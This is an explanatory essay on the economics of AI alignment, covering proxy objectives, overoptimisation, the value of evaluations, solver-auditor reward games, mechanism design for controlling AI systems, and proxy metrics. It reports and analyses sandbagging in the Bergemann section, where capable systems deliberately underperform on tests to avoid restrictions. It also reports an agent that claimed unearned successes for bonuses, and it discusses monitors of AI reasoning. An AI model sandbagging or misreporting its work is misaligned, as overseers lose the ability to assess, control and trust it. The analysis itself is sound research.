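Principals rarely know R in advance. If it is equally likely to be 10 million or 90 million, the best choice is B, with an expected net value of $46.5 million. A principal who could learn R first would train A in the low case and C in the high one, which would raise the expected value to $56 million, so a perfect forecast is worth $9.5 million. Without a forecast, the principal can launch A and observe demand. If 5 million requests are enough to tell the two cases apart, and the principal switches to C only when demand is high, the expected value is $53.5 million after paying to train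 both.

### Choosing a level

*Modeling some failure modes of AI* has an example in which the principal sets the level of a proxy and the outcome is

x = 1 − (x̂ − α)².

The outcome is best, at 1, when x̂ equals α, and gets worse on either side. Suppose the benefit is x itself and each unit of x̂ costs k. The principal then maximises 1 − (x̂ − α)² − kx̂. At the maximum, a tiny change in x̂ makes no difference to the total, so the derivative is zero:

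2(α − x̂) = k, which gives x̂ = α − k/2.

In this first-order condition, the left side is the extra benefit from slightly more x̂, and the right side is the extra cost. The principal stops short of α and delivers 1 − k²/4. With α = 1 and k = 0.4, the principal sets x̂ = 0.8, delivers 0.96 and nets 0.64. Delivering the last 0.04 would cost another 0.08. If the outcome were worth ten times as much, the shortfall would be a hundredth as large, so principals with more at stake should come much closer to the best outcome.

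The principal can also pay to lower α by changing the system so that it works best at a cheaper setting of the proxy. Net value is 1 − kα + k²/4, so lowering α by one unit is worth k. If lowering α by m costs m², the principal should choose m = k/2. In the example, α falls from 1 to 0.8, which saves 0.08 and costs 0.04. The system still delivers 0.96, so the principal gains only from the lower cost.

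The series notes that the principal in this example knows how x̂ leads to x, so "alignment" is just a change in the cost function. A principal who is wrong about that link faces a different kind of loss.

### Choosing how far to train

Let d measure how far training has moved a system from its starting point. Suppose the system delivers value d(1 − 0.1d) and earns a proxy score of d(1 − 0.04d), and training costs k per unit of d. The value formula has the same shape as the overoptimisation curve that Gao and colleagues found for best-of-n sampling.

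A principal who knows the true curve stops when 1 − 0.2d = k, which gives d = 5(1 − k), while one who trusts the score stops when 1 − 0.08d = k, which gives d = 12.5(1 − k).

| Principal | k | Stops at d | Proxy score | Value delivered | Net of training cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knows the true curve | 0.4 | 3 | 2.64 | 2.10 | 0.90 |
| Knows the true curve | 0.1 | 4.5 | 3.69 | 2.48 | 2.03 |
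| Trusts the score | 0.4 | 7.5 | 5.25 | 1.88 | −1.13 |
| Trusts the score | 0.1 | 11.25 | 6.19 | −1.41 | −2.53 |

The value delivered peaks at d = 5, and the informed principal always stops before that because the last steps add less than they cost. The trusting principal trains too far when k is at or below 0.4. Cheaper training helps the informed principal but harms the trusting one, whose extra training turns a mediocre system into one that is worse than nothing. The trusting principal would not notice this harm in the accounts, which would show a profit of 2.25 before training became cheaper and 5.06 after.

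Knowing the true curve is worth 2.03 more than trusting the score when k is 0.4, and 4.56 more when k is 0.1. Evaluation becomes more valuable as k falls and training gets cheaper, because a principal misled by the score uses the savings to train further in the wrong direction.

Even partial doubt about the score helps a lot. Suppose the principal gives equal probability to the score being accurate and to the true curve being d(1 − 0.1d). The average of the two curves is d(1 − 0.07d), so at k = 0.4 the principal stops at about 4.3. If the pessimistic curve is true, the net value is 0.73, compared with 0.90 under full knowledge.

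The principal could also measure the true value during training. With k = 0.4 and a check after each unit of d, the gains are 0.9, 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3. The fourth gain is below the cost of 0.4, so the principal stops at d = 4 with a net value of 0.8 before paying for the checks. If each check costs more than 0.2, the principal would do better not to train. A paper listed by MATS, a research and education programme, turns this idea into an early-stopping rule, with a proof that the rule avoids the harmful part of training. It also gives a method for maximising the worst-case reward when the true objective is uncertain. In the example with two possible curves, a principal who cared only about the worst case would stop at d = 3.

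A constant cost per unit of d is a simplification. With best-of-n sampling, raising d from 3 to 4.5 means choosing from about 1.7 billion answers instead of 22,000. Each further unit therefore costs far more than the last, and a principal would stop much earlier than it would if the cost were constant.

### What an evaluation is worth

The firm that automates its production, in the example from the blog series, has a system that overshoots, so that x = x̂ + δ. Suppose δ is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 2, and the loss is the squared distance between x and the level the firm wants. If the firm aims s below that level, its expected loss is

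(1 − s)² + 1/3.

The first term is the square of the average miss. The second is the variance of δ, which no fixed correction can remove.

A firm that doesn't know about the overshoot sets s = 0 and expects to hit its target, but its expected loss is 4/3. A firm that knows the average overshoot sets s = 1, which cuts the expected loss by 1, to 1/3. Learning δ exactly before setting x̂ removes the remaining 1/3. A few rough tests of a new system's typical behaviour may therefore be worth more than an expensive test that measures it precisely.

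A test that shows only which half of the range δ falls in cuts the loss from 1/3 to 1/12, so it is worth 0.25. A second halving is worth 0.0625 and a third 0.016, so if each test costs 0.05, the firm should buy two. The best correction depends on how loss is measured. If loss is proportional to the distance from the target, and overshooting adds three times as much loss per unit as undershooting, the firm should aim 1.5 below the target, so that it overshoots only a quarter of the time.

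These values assume that the firm can act on the result. If x̂ is already fixed, even a perfect measurement of δ is worth nothing.

A principal who pays for results without checking them can end up worse off. In Su's simulation of 2,700 tasks per run, an agent that earned bonuses for the successes it claimed had a true success rate of 54.7 per cent, compared with 54.4 per cent without bonuses. The bonuses reduced the principal's net value from 5,269 to −3,166, because they cost money and barely raised the true success rate.

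### Searching for a reward by trial

The calculations so far require a curve or a probability distribution for the system's response. *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment* assumes that the model responds to the reward according to a known mathematical rule, so the principal, who moves first, can work out the best reward in advance. A developer who doesn't know the rule has to try a reward, train on it and look at the result.

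In *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction*, Agarwal, Lin and colleagues (2026) search in this way for rewards for two models at once. A solver writes code or declines to answer, and an auditor decides whether to challenge the code. The search is harder because both models learn from rewards, and a reward that improves the solver can weaken the auditor.

In their basic model, the auditor gains g for catching a bad answer, loses f for challenging a good one and pays a for every audit. The solver gains Ω from a bad answer, perhaps because persuasive errors earned reward in earlier training, and loses P if an audit catches it. Neither side can gain by changing its behaviour when

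share of good answers = (g − a)/(g + f), and

share of answers audited = Ω/P.

With g = f = 1, a = 0.1, Ω = 0.5 and P = 2, 45 per cent of answers are good and the auditor checks 25 per cent of all answers. Doubling the penalty P halves the auditing rate to 12.5 per cent but leaves the share of good answers at 45 per cent. If that share rose any higher, the auditor would lose by auditing and would stop, and the solver would go back to bad answers. Making audits free raises the share of good answers to 50 per cent, while removing the penalty for false alarms instead raises it to 90 per cent.

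Economists know this result from models of policing and inspection. Agarwal and colleagues note that people in laboratory experiments respond to penalties more than the formula predicts. Models in training may also never settle at the balance point, because each keeps reacting to the other. The researchers therefore judge rewards by the behaviour they produce in training, and let the rewards change as it goes on.

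The search has two levels. In the outer level, a controller picks one of eight reward profiles, which differ in settings such as the solver's reward for declining and the auditor's penalty for a false alarm. In the inner level, the solver trains on that profile while the auditor stays fixed, then the auditor trains while the solver stays fixed. The controller tests both on fresh problems and scores the results by the principal's own values.

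| Outcome | Value to the principal |
|---|---|
| Correct code, no challenge | 1.0 |
| Wrong code, auditor catches it | 0.5 |
| Solver declines | 0.1 |
| Correct code, false alarm | −0.3 |
| Wrong code, auditor misses it | −1.0 |

The controller uses Thompson sampling, a standard method for choosing between options with uncertain payoffs. It keeps a running average for each profile, with more weight on recent results, and draws a random number around each average. The draws vary more for profiles it has tried less. It picks the profile with the highest draw, so it favours profiles that have done well but keeps testing the others.

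Agarwal and colleagues ran this for 80 rounds with two copies of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen coding model. Wrong attempts at a solution fell from 61.9 to 28.6 per cent of all responses. With fixed rewards, or with a solver trained alone, the share stayed at about 60 per cent. Under one of the fixed reward profiles, the auditor was declining to challenge 99.7 per cent of the time partway through training.

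On a separate set of 400 programming problems, wrong attempts made up 57 per cent of responses, compared with 84 per cent under a simple fixed reward. But the solver declined so often that it solved fewer problems, and it was worth less to the principal than the untrained model. It was mostly right to decline, since it failed 99 per cent of the declined problems when the researchers forced it to answer them.

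The value table partly explains this. A wrong answer that the auditor catches is worth 0.5, while declining is worth 0.1. If the auditor catches more than 73 per cent of errors, the principal does better when the solver submits an answer certain to be wrong than when it declines. Few principals would want that, and in practice the search can be no better than the values the principal gives it.

It is also unclear whether the benefit came from learning which rewards were best or just from varying them, because Agarwal and colleagues compared the method with fixed rewards but not with random switching. The controller tried each of the eight profiles between 8 and 11 times in 80 rounds, much as it would have by picking at random. Its final estimates ranged only from 0.260 to 0.278, and the random spread in its draws was roughly twenty times as wide as that range. The main comparison used only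 one training run per method.

The principal's value in this study leaves out the cost c. The adaptive run was allocated 60 H100-hours, a third of them for evaluation, while training the solver alone took about 20. At $2 an hour, that is $120 against $40. The difference is trivial here, but a proportional increase would be large for a $30 million training run. In a test of how often to change the rewards, 40 long rounds gave better results than 80 medium or 160 short ones with about the same amount of training, so frequent changes can waste part of the budget. A cheaper auditor with 3 billion parameters also worked.

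For tasks that no program can check, Agarwal and colleagues propose having a more expensive judge review every answer the auditor flags and a random share of the rest. If the auditor flags 20 per cent of a million answers and the judge also reviews 5 per cent of the others, it reviews 240,000 in total. At $1 a review, that saves $760,000 compared with reviewing every answer.

The random reviews stop the auditor from hiding errors by not flagging them, but on their own they only weakly deter the solver from giving bad answers. With an accurate judge and Ω = 0.5, the penalty must be above 10 to make bad answers unprofitable if the solver faces only the 5 per cent random check. If the auditor also flags 80 per cent of bad answers, a penalty above 0.62 is enough. Rare reviews also make the principal's estimates noisy, since each unflagged answer the judge sees has to represent 20 unflagged answers.

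The method still needs a judge who can tell good answers from bad. A comment on *alignment as equilibrium design*, a LessWrong forum post about the work, argues that without such a judge, a developer is asking for good behaviour that nobody can check. Success would then depend on how the system generalises from its training.

### Systems with hidden aims and abilities

A principal may have to decide how much freedom to give a system before knowing what it can do or what it has learned to pursue. In *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control*, Bergemann, Koh and Morris (2026) study this problem with tools economists use to design auctions and contracts. They define a system's preferences as a consistent pattern of choices, whatever produces it inside the network.

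The central assumption is that a system can hide a capability but can't fake one. A strong programmer, for example, can fail a coding test on purpose. Deliberate underperformance is called sandbagging, and it can benefit a system if the principal gives more freedom to systems with lower scores.

In the main example, the right action θ is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and only the system sees it. The principal's loss from an action is its squared distance from θ, while the system prefers θ + b, where b is its bias. The principal can cap the action, as with a spending limit. For a known bias below one half, the best cap is the lower of 1 − b and the system's own limit. A tighter cap would block too many actions that the principal wants.

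Suppose a weak system can take actions up to 0.7 and has a bias of 0.4, while a strong one can take actions up to 1 and has a bias of 0.1. The best caps are then 0.6 and 0.9, respectively. Because the weak system can't pass the test and the strong one has no reason to fail it, testing gives the principal the same result as knowing both systems perfectly.

If the biases are reversed, the best caps are 0.7 for the weak system and 0.6 for the strong one, so the strong system gains by posing as the weak one. When the two are equally likely, the principal's best option is a cap of 0.7 for both, which requires no test. Bergemann and colleagues prove that testing is worth nothing to the principal if bias rises with capability, and is as good as full information if bias falls. A test that the strong system couldn't fake would help when bias rises with capability, but in this example it would reduce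 the average loss by only about 4 per cent because the two ideal caps are so close.

Nobody knows which case describes future systems. Bergemann and colleagues quote policies from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI that put stricter conditions on more capable models, and such conditions can reward underperformance. They also cite experiments in which models scored lower after learning that a high score would lead to restrictions or the removal of a skill.

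The analysis assumes that the principal commits in advance to how it will respond to each test result. *Imperfect Recall and AI delegation* (Chen, Ghersengorin and Petersen, 2024) shows that without such a commitment, testing can help only if the system has imperfect recall. A system that can't remember whether it has already faced the task can't be sure that it isn't being tested now.

How much the principal gains from learning a system's bias also depends on the available controls. Suppose a system can choose any action and its bias is equally likely to be 0.1 or 0.3. If it acts freely, the expected loss is the square of the average bias plus the variance of the bias, 0.04 + 0.01, the same split as in the overshoot example. The formulas of Bergemann and colleagues give the following losses.

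| Control | Principal knows only the odds | Principal knows the bias | Value of knowing |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.050 | 0.050 | 0 |
| A cap on actions | 0.033 | 0.031 | 0.002 |
| A reward that offsets the bias | 0.010 | 0 | 0.010 |

A principal who can only set a cap should pay very little for a precise measurement, because the cap already prevents much of the damage. A principal who can retrain the system should pay five times as much. Asking the system about its bias would not help the principal set the cap, because in this version any system can report any bias, and a single cap does as well as any menu of permissions.

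The cap also affects which training method is worth buying. Bergemann and colleagues consider methods that reduce average bias but leave the principal less certain about the bias that remains. In their numerical example, a principal who will let the system act freely picks a method with an average bias of about 0.31 and a standard deviation of 0.11. A principal who will set the best cap picks one with an average bias of 0.28 and a standard deviation of 0.20. The second principal accepts nearly twice the uncertainty because the cap limits the worst cases. A developer that chooses its training method first and adds permissions later may therefore pay for the wrong method.

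Often the principal can't measure the system's bias but has a weaker model that can, for example by reading the system's reasoning. This monitor may also be biased. Suppose its bias is 0.1, and the system's is 0.3 with probability p and otherwise zero. The principal could let the monitor approve or reject the system, choose its permissions, or set its reward. If the monitor sets the reward, the system takes on exactly the monitor's bias, so the loss is 0.01 whatever p is. If the monitor can only approve or reject, the loss is 0.09p. Approval is the best option when p is below about 9 per cent, choosing permissions is best between 9 and 12 per cent, and setting the reward is best above that. The principal should therefore give a biased monitor more control when the system is more likely to be biased.

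Bergemann and colleagues also construct a menu of rewards that removes the monitor's influence entirely if the principal knows a limit on its bias. Each reward cancels one possible bias in the system. If the monitor picks the wrong one, the system sometimes takes an extreme action that the monitor dislikes, so the monitor does best by choosing correctly. The menu is hard to use in practice because the monitor must know the system's bias exactly, and the deterrent works only if the system would actually take extreme actions after a wrong choice.

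Another of their designs uses two systems with opposite biases and ties each one's reward to the difference between their actions. That difference reveals both biases, and the rewards then correct them. With biases of 0.2 and −0.2, the combined loss can fall from 0.08 to 0.0008 or less. Such large corrections are possible because a training reward, unlike a wage, costs the principal nothing to increase. But the principal must know in advance how the two biases are related and must pay to train and host two systems.

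This analysis covers a single round, as Bergemann and colleagues acknowledge. The economics newsletter Knowledge Problem argues that a design fixed in advance can't correct itself, and offers as a model electricity markets in which household devices bid for power every few minutes. When demand approaches the network's limit, the price rises and demand falls. In a year-long trial with more than a hundred households, those on real-time prices saved 27 per cent on their bills. But a power company can measure the load on its network directly, whereas a principal who can measure only the proxy would adjust the system towards the proxy's errors.

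## When training on the principal's own objective is a mistake

A principal usually trains on a proxy because the true objective is hard to state or expensive to measure. But a principal who can state the true objective exactly may still get more of what it wants by training on something else. Training algorithms learn imperfectly, and the objective affects both how well they learn and what the finished system does.

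### Learning and choosing

Suppose a hospital wants a classifier to read chest X-rays for pneumonia, and decides that a missed case is 99 times as bad as a false alarm because a missed case can be fatal while a false alarm is an inconvenience. Developers often put such a ratio into the loss, the number that training tries to reduce. Here, that would mean counting pneumonia images 99 times as much as others. Autor, Caplin and colleagues (2025) tested this method in *Misaligned by Design* and found that it produced worse classifiers, even when judged by the weighted loss.

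In their explanation, a classifier does two jobs. It learns how likely pneumonia is in each X-ray, and it chooses what to report. Lecture slides from MIT (2026) describe the difference using the curve of trade-offs between missed cases and false alarms. Learning determines which curve is available, and choosing means picking a point on it. The 99-to-1 weights are right for choosing the point, but training with them can leave the hospital with a worse curve.

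In the usual loss for classifiers, an image costs −w ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the correct class and w is that class's weight. If the model has learned that the chance of pneumonia is q, the report that minimises its expected loss is

p = 99q / (99q + 1 − q).

With equal weights, the best report is simply q.

| Chance of pneumonia (q) | Best report, equal weights | Best report, 99-to-1 weights |
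|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 50% |
| 10% | 10% | 92% |
| 50% | 50% | 99% |
| 90% | 90% | 99.9% |

The weighted model assigns a high probability of pneumonia to almost any X-ray that is at all suspicious, so learning more about those X-rays reduces its loss only slightly. Suppose half of a set of X-rays show pneumonia and the model can't yet tell which. It then learns to sort the set into two equal groups, with pneumonia in 90 per cent of one and 10 per cent of the other. With equal weights of 1, the average loss falls by 0.37. With weights of 1.98 and 0.02, which are in a ratio of 99 to 1 and still average 1, it falls by only 0.017. Multiplying both weights by a constant doesn't help, because engineers would have to make each training step smaller to compensate.

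The small reward is correct in one respect. With these costs, the hospital should act on any chance of pneumonia above 1 per cent, so it would treat both groups the same way. But unlike a perfect learner, a network learns gradually, and the visual features that separate the two groups may be the ones it later needs for borderline cases.

Near the 1 per cent threshold, the weights slightly strengthen the incentive to split a group. Splitting a group with a 1 per cent chance into halves with chances of 0.1 and 1.9 per cent lowers the weighted loss by 0.0057 and the unweighted loss by 0.0050. Autor and colleagues therefore allow that weighted training might work best where early learning is very easy.

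### Results on X-rays and photographs

The X-ray experiments used 91,324 images, each labelled with a single disease or none. The researchers trained a 121-layer network on 70 per cent of them for 40 passes, testing it after each one. For photographs, they further trained a vision transformer, which has an architecture similar to a language model's, on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, standard image sets with 10 and 100 classes. They gave extra weight to the hardest class in each set, cats in CIFAR-10 and maple trees in CIFAR-100.

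They compared two methods, with five training runs for each. In weighted training, the chosen class counted 99 times as much as any other. In the alternative, every class counted equally during training, and they then applied the weights to the finished model's probabilities using the formula above. They scaled the weights so that both methods started with the same expected loss. In one further X-ray test, they weighted each class by its rarity instead.

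| Class with extra weight | Loss: weighted training | Loss: corrected afterwards | Reduction in loss | Gain in classification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia | 0.805 | 0.749 | 6.96% | 5.82% |
| Pneumothorax | 0.370 | 0.347 | 6.22% | 2.25% |
| Cardiomegaly | 0.401 | 0.383 | 4.49% | 0% |
| Infiltration | 0.214 | 0.211 | 1.40% | 0% |
| All, by rarity | 0.723 | 0.696 | 3.73% | 4.00% |
| Cats (CIFAR-10) | 0.033 | 0.024 | 27.3% | 0.10% |
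| Maple trees (CIFAR-100) | 0.188 | 0.159 | 15.4% | 0.94% |

Both loss columns use the weighted loss, so weighted training did worse every time on the loss it was trained to minimize. In every case except infiltration, the worst corrected run had a lower loss than the best weighted run. The last column shows the gain in the weighted value of correct labels, which is closer to what a hospital cares about. These gains are mostly smaller, and two round to zero at three decimal places, because a better probability helps only when it changes the label. The large improvement for cats reduces a loss that was already tiny.

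The correction is essential. Without it, the model trained on equal weights did significantly worse than the weighted one on both measures.

It is less clear why weighted training does worse. Pneumonia appears in roughly 190 of the training images, about 0.3 per cent, and under 99-to-1 weights those images account for more than a fifth of the total weight. Weighted training may therefore do worse because it depends so heavily on a small sample. Autor and colleagues consider a related statistical explanation and reject it because, if it were right, equal weights should do better even without the correction. That doesn't settle the matter, since uncorrected probabilities would score badly on a weighted measure however well the model had learned.

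Earlier studies found little difference between applying the costs during training and applying them afterwards. Three of the same researchers studied pneumonia alone, with only two classes, and found a statistically significant but small effect. They suspect that the problem grows with the number of classes.

Correcting after training also saves money. A hospital that revises its ratio from 99 to 50 can change one number in the formula, but with weighted training it would have to retrain the model. Two hospitals with different ratios can also share one model. If the classifier's probabilities are reliable, the principal has little reason to start with weighted training.

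### Rewards for agents with limited abilities

An agent that takes a long series of actions doesn't produce one probability that the principal can correct afterwards, so the principal may have to change the reward itself. Singh, Lewis and colleagues, in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, define the optimal reward as

r* = the r that maximises E[F(h)],

where r is the reward the agent learns from, h is everything that happens over its lifetime and F is the designer's own score for that history. The designer's score is itself one of the possible rewards, so the best reward can't do worse than it. The researchers wanted to explain why animals explore and play when evolution selects only for reproductive success.

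One of their examples is a simulated bird in a maze with three dead-end corridors. A worm sits at the end of one corridor. When the bird eats it, a new worm appears at the end of one of the other two. The bird can't see a worm until reaching it and doesn't remember which corridors it has checked. It learns a model of the maze and always follows the best plan according to that model. The designer wants the bird to eat as many worms as possible in 10,000 steps.

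The researchers searched over rewards of the form

a × (1 if the bird has just eaten) + b × (1 − 1/c),

where c is the number of steps since the bird last took the same action in the same situation. The second term is a bonus for novelty. It is zero for an action the bird took one step ago and 0.9 for one it last took ten steps ago.

| Reward | a | b | Worms eaten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Designer's own objective | 1 | 0 | 1.1 |
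| None (random movement) | 0 | 0 | 60.5 |
| Best found | 0.147 | 0.989 | 408.7 |

With the designer's own objective, the bird does far worse than one moving at random. Its model predicts food where it found food before, but the next worm is always somewhere else, so the bird gets stuck. With the novelty bonus, it searches the corridors systematically. It still needs some reward for eating, or it usually wouldn't eat the worms it found.

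The advantage comes from the bird's limitations. *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness* (Sorg, Singh and Lewis, 2010) let the bird see the worm but limited how many steps ahead it could plan. With no planning, the bird moved at random and no reward helped. Once it could plan eight steps ahead, enough to reach a worm from anywhere in the maze, the designer's own objective was the best reward. A different reward helped only at planning depths between these two, where it sometimes helped at least as much as two extra steps of planning.

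A principal can compare the cost of finding a better reward with the cost of a more capable agent. In longer runs of the maze where the worm is hidden, Sorg and colleagues found that an agent given the best reward ate about 745 worms per 10,000 steps, while an agent that kept track of the corridors it had checked ate about 1,153. The best reward recovered most of the value of a better memory, but a principal who could add the memory cheaply should add it.

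Finding the reward can be expensive. In another experiment, where the agent had to open boxes to get food, Singh and colleagues tried 54,000 reward functions. In *Strong Mitigation*, Bratman, Singh and colleagues call such results "weak mitigation" of limited computing power, because they show only that better rewards exist. A principal also has to pay for the search, though it may be able to reuse the reward it finds. Two mazes confused the agent in different ways, yet in the second it earned 97 per cent as much with the reward tuned for the first as with the reward tuned for the second.

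Language models provide a more recent example. Developers who train on checked answers usually reward each attempt separately, a measure called pass@1. Chen, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Pass@k Training for Adaptively Balancing Exploration and Exploitation of Large Reasoning Models*, report that this makes models favour safe approaches and stop improving too early. They instead rewarded a group of k attempts if at least one succeeded. If each attempt has an independent chance p of success, the group succeeds with probability

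1 − (1 − p)^k.

With k = 8, raising p from 5 to 6 per cent raises the group's chance from 34 to 39 per cent, while raising p from 90 to 91 per cent barely changes it. The reward therefore directs training towards hard problems. In tests on logic puzzles, a 7-billion-parameter model trained first with this reward kept improving in later training and did better than with the usual reward alone.

A principal whose customers see only one answer still cares about pass@1 and uses the group reward to improve it. But the two can conflict. *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* (2026) studies a model in which prompts share a set of strategies. It proves that in this model, once the strategies specialise, every update that raises average pass@1 lowers success on some prompt. The principal should check which prompts get worse before deciding how far to optimise either measure.

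### Quick measures and slow ones

Sometimes the principal can measure the true objective, but only slowly and with a lot of noise. Technology companies often face this problem in A/B tests, where they give a product change to a random group of users and compare them with everyone else. A company may want to know whether a change keeps subscribers for years, but has to decide within weeks.

Tripuraneni, Richardson and colleagues (2023), in *Choosing a Proxy Metric from Past Experiments*, measure the quality of a proxy by how closely its observed effect in a test tracks the change's true effect on the long-term outcome:

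quality = r / √(1 + N/S).

Here r is the correlation, across many product changes, between the true effect on the proxy and the true effect on the outcome. N is the variance of the measurement error in a single test, and S is the variance of the proxy's true effects across those changes. Doubling the number of users halves N, so the best measure depends on the size of the test. In the invented example below, a test with 1 million users has an N/S of 0.5 for ratings, 8 for return visits and 24 for renewals.

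| Measure | r | Quality, 1m users | 16m users | 100m users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ratings on the day | 0.6 | **0.49** | 0.59 | 0.60 |
| Return visits within a month | 0.9 | 0.30 | **0.73** | 0.87 |
| Renewals after a year | 1.0 | 0.20 | 0.63 | **0.90** |

Renewals are the true objective here, yet they are the worst guide in the smallest test and the best in the largest.

The formula leaves out delay, which can favour the quick measure even in a large test. If true effects follow a normal distribution centred on zero, the average gain from adopting every change that measures positive is proportional to quality. With 100 million users, the average gain from a ratings test is two-thirds of that from a renewals test. But if a ratings test takes two weeks and a renewals test takes a year, a company that runs one test at a time can complete 26 ratings tests in a year. If it has enough ideas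 to test, it gains about 17 times as much in that year by using ratings.

Estimating r takes care because both measurements come from the same users. If a test group happens to contain unusually keen users, they will give higher ratings and stay longer, whatever the change did. In an artificial example from Tripuraneni and colleagues, the true effects have a correlation of 0.2, but the errors have a correlation of 0.7 and twice the variance, so the raw results show a correlation of about 0.53. The researchers use a statistical model of many past tests to separate the true effects from the errors.

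They applied the method to 307 tests of a recommendation system, combining three short-term metrics with weights that changed with the size of each test. On held-out tests, the combination had a quality of 0.302, compared with 0.258 for the best single metric and 0.279 for an earlier way of combining them. Under their assumptions, a quality of 0.302 means that the proxy points in the right direction about 60 per cent of the time, which is useful over hundreds of decisions but weak evidence for any one of them. *Pareto optimal proxy metrics* (2023) addresses the same trade-off by jointly optimising a proxy's sensitivity and its correlation with the long-term target.

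If the true measure is available but noisy, the principal can combine it with the proxy. *Blending Proxy Metrics with a North Star* (Chou, 2026) did this for a Netflix programme that wanted to increase plays and used clicks as a proxy. Of 50 versions in 15 tests, about 60 per cent had a statistically significant effect on clicks and only 25 per cent on plays. The best weight on clicks was 100 per cent in tests with fewer than about 2 million users per group, 52 per cent at 5 million, and about 10 per cent at 25 million. Clicks alone gave better expected results than plays alone at every test size in the data, and the blend did at least as well as either.

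A larger test can't fix a misaligned proxy. Chou simulated changes that had no true effect on the outcome. Relying on the proxy alone produced more false positives as the tests grew, unless the proxy and the outcome were perfectly correlated. With more data, the company became more certain about effects on clicks that had no bearing on plays.

### Checking the substitute

In each of these cases, the researchers knew the true objective and used it to judge the substitute. Autor and colleagues compared their classifiers on the weighted loss, Singh and colleagues counted worms, and the companies had long-term outcomes from past tests. A firm that trains on thumbs-up ratings because they cost almost nothing hasn't made this comparison. The saving may still justify its choice under the decision rule, but the firm should not expect a better assistant than it would get by training on its own objective.

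A firm that can measure the true objective on a small scale could train pilot versions on each objective and compare the results. If the version trained on the proxy resolves more requests, the firm has a reason besides cost to use the proxy. The pilot needs about as much training as the full run, because a proxy that omits something important can do well at first and fail later. Correlations from past A/B tests have a similar weakness. Tripuraneni and colleagues assume that future changes resemble past ones, but a model trained to maximise clicks may find ways of getting them that no product team has tested.

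The firm should also repeat the comparison when it changes models. Sorg and colleagues expect substitute rewards to help less as agents become less limited, so a reward that compensates for one model's weaknesses may limit how well the next model performs.

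## What the public receives

A principal whose proxy works well gets what it wants from the system. Whether that helps the public depends on how far the principal and the public want the same thing. Korinek and Balwit (2022), in *Aligned with Whom?*, distinguish direct alignment from social alignment. A system has direct alignment if it pursues its operator's goals, whatever it does to others. It has social alignment if its goals are consistent with those of society, counting the welfare of everyone it affects. In the notation of the decision rule, direct alignment concerns the difference between x̂ and x, and social alignment adds the difference between ρ and u.

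In one example, Mark runs a social network and builds a recommender that maximises engagement but also increases political polarisation. If this dismays Mark, his goal was too narrow and direct alignment has failed. If he finds out and carries on, social alignment has failed. The software and its effects are the same in both cases, so an outsider who sees only the system's behaviour can't tell which kind of alignment failed. A dismayed Mark would pay for a better proxy once he knew of one, but an indifferent Mark would need some outside reason to change.

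The second gap is externalities, which are effects on people who neither agreed to them nor were compensated for them. Social alignment requires a principal to weigh these effects properly, not necessarily eliminate them. Some are positive, as when a tool for scientific discovery is worth far more to the public than to its developer, who may then invest too little in it.

Writing public utility as a single number u also hides disagreement. Suppose an assistant makes nine customers $10 better off each and a tenth $20 worse off. The assistant raises u if u is the sum of everyone's gains and losses, but lowers it if u tracks only the person who does worst. Korinek and Balwit cite Arrow's proof that no method short of dictatorship can reliably combine individual preferences into a complete and rational social ranking. They therefore require only that a socially aligned system not contradict the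 rankings on which society broadly agrees.

### Safety and performance

The second gap can arise even when the principal and the public like and dislike the same outcomes. Suppose a principal chooses levels of performance p and safety s. The outcome is good (+p) with probability s/(1 + s) and bad (−p) otherwise, so s is the odds of a good outcome, and s = 19 means a 95 per cent chance. The average outcome is p(s − 1)/(s + 1), so a principal who cares only about the average wants more performance whenever s is above 1.

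Someone who dislikes risk minds a loss more than they enjoy an equal gain. A standard way to represent this is to value an outcome at

(1 − e^(−ax))/a,

where a measures aversion to risk. A very small gain is worth the same whatever a is, but a large loss hurts more when a is higher. Let a be 1 for the principal and 2 for the public. At s = 19, and before any costs, their expected values are as follows.

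| Performance (p) | Value to principal | Value to public |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.34 | 0.26 |
| 0.75 | 0.45 | 0.28 |
| 1 | 0.51 | 0.25 |
| 1.5 | 0.56 | −0.03 |
| 2 | 0.50 | −0.87 |

For a given s, the best level of performance is ln(s)/(2a), where a is aversion to risk. This is 1.47 for the principal and 0.74 for the public, which is twice as averse to risk. Near the level the principal prefers, the public would be slightly better off with no system.

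The public also gains more from safety than the principal does. With p at 1.5, raising the chance of a good outcome from 95 to 99 per cent is worth 0.17 to the principal and 0.40 to the public. If the improvement costs 0.30, the principal won't pay for it.

Each of these comparisons holds one choice fixed. If the principal can choose both p and s, and each unit of either costs 0.01, it picks p = 1.45 and s = 19. A public that paid the same costs would pick p = 0.60 and s = 11. It would buy less safety in total because it has less at stake, but more per unit of performance. A regulator who asks only for extra safety may therefore miss the change the public wants most, a less ambitious system.

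The public may well be the more cautious party in practice, because a company can lose no more than it owns, while the harm it does to others can be much greater.

### Preferring different amounts

In the automation example from *Modeling some failure modes of AI*, which draws on work by the economists Acemoglu and Restrepo, workers and the firm disagree about the outcome itself. Suppose workers do best when the firm automates 40 per cent of tasks and the firm does best at 70. Each side's loss, in dollars, is 100 times the square of the distance in percentage points from its preferred level. The firm picks 70, which costs the workers $90,000. At 55 per cent, each side would lose $22,500. The workers would gain $67,500 from the move and the firm would lose $22,500, so the workers could pay the firm enough to leave both better off.

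Workers are only part of the public, however. Customers who pay lower prices because of an AI system would probably consider it worth having even if it displaced some jobs. Korinek and Balwit count falling wages among the externalities of AI, but add that such a system may still be worth having if it creates a lot of value.

The blog series also has an example in which the principal picks the right amount and the public still gains nothing. A content provider without competitors charges users the most they would pay, so its revenue equals u(x), and it chooses the amount of content that maximises u(x) − c(x). Suppose u is 10x − x² and c is 2x. The provider supplies 4 units, worth 24 to users, at a cost of 8, and keeps the whole surplus of 16. A planner who counted users and provider equally would supply the same amount, so the two would disagree only about who gets the surplus.

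That result depends on the provider earning what the content is worth to its users. A provider funded by advertising earns money from users' attention instead, and people don't always value the content that holds their attention.

### Predicting spending instead of illness

Many American health systems run programmes that give extra care to patients with complex needs. Places are limited, so the systems use software to pick the patients. One widely used algorithm came from Optum, part of UnitedHealth Group, and scored patients by the predicted cost of their care.

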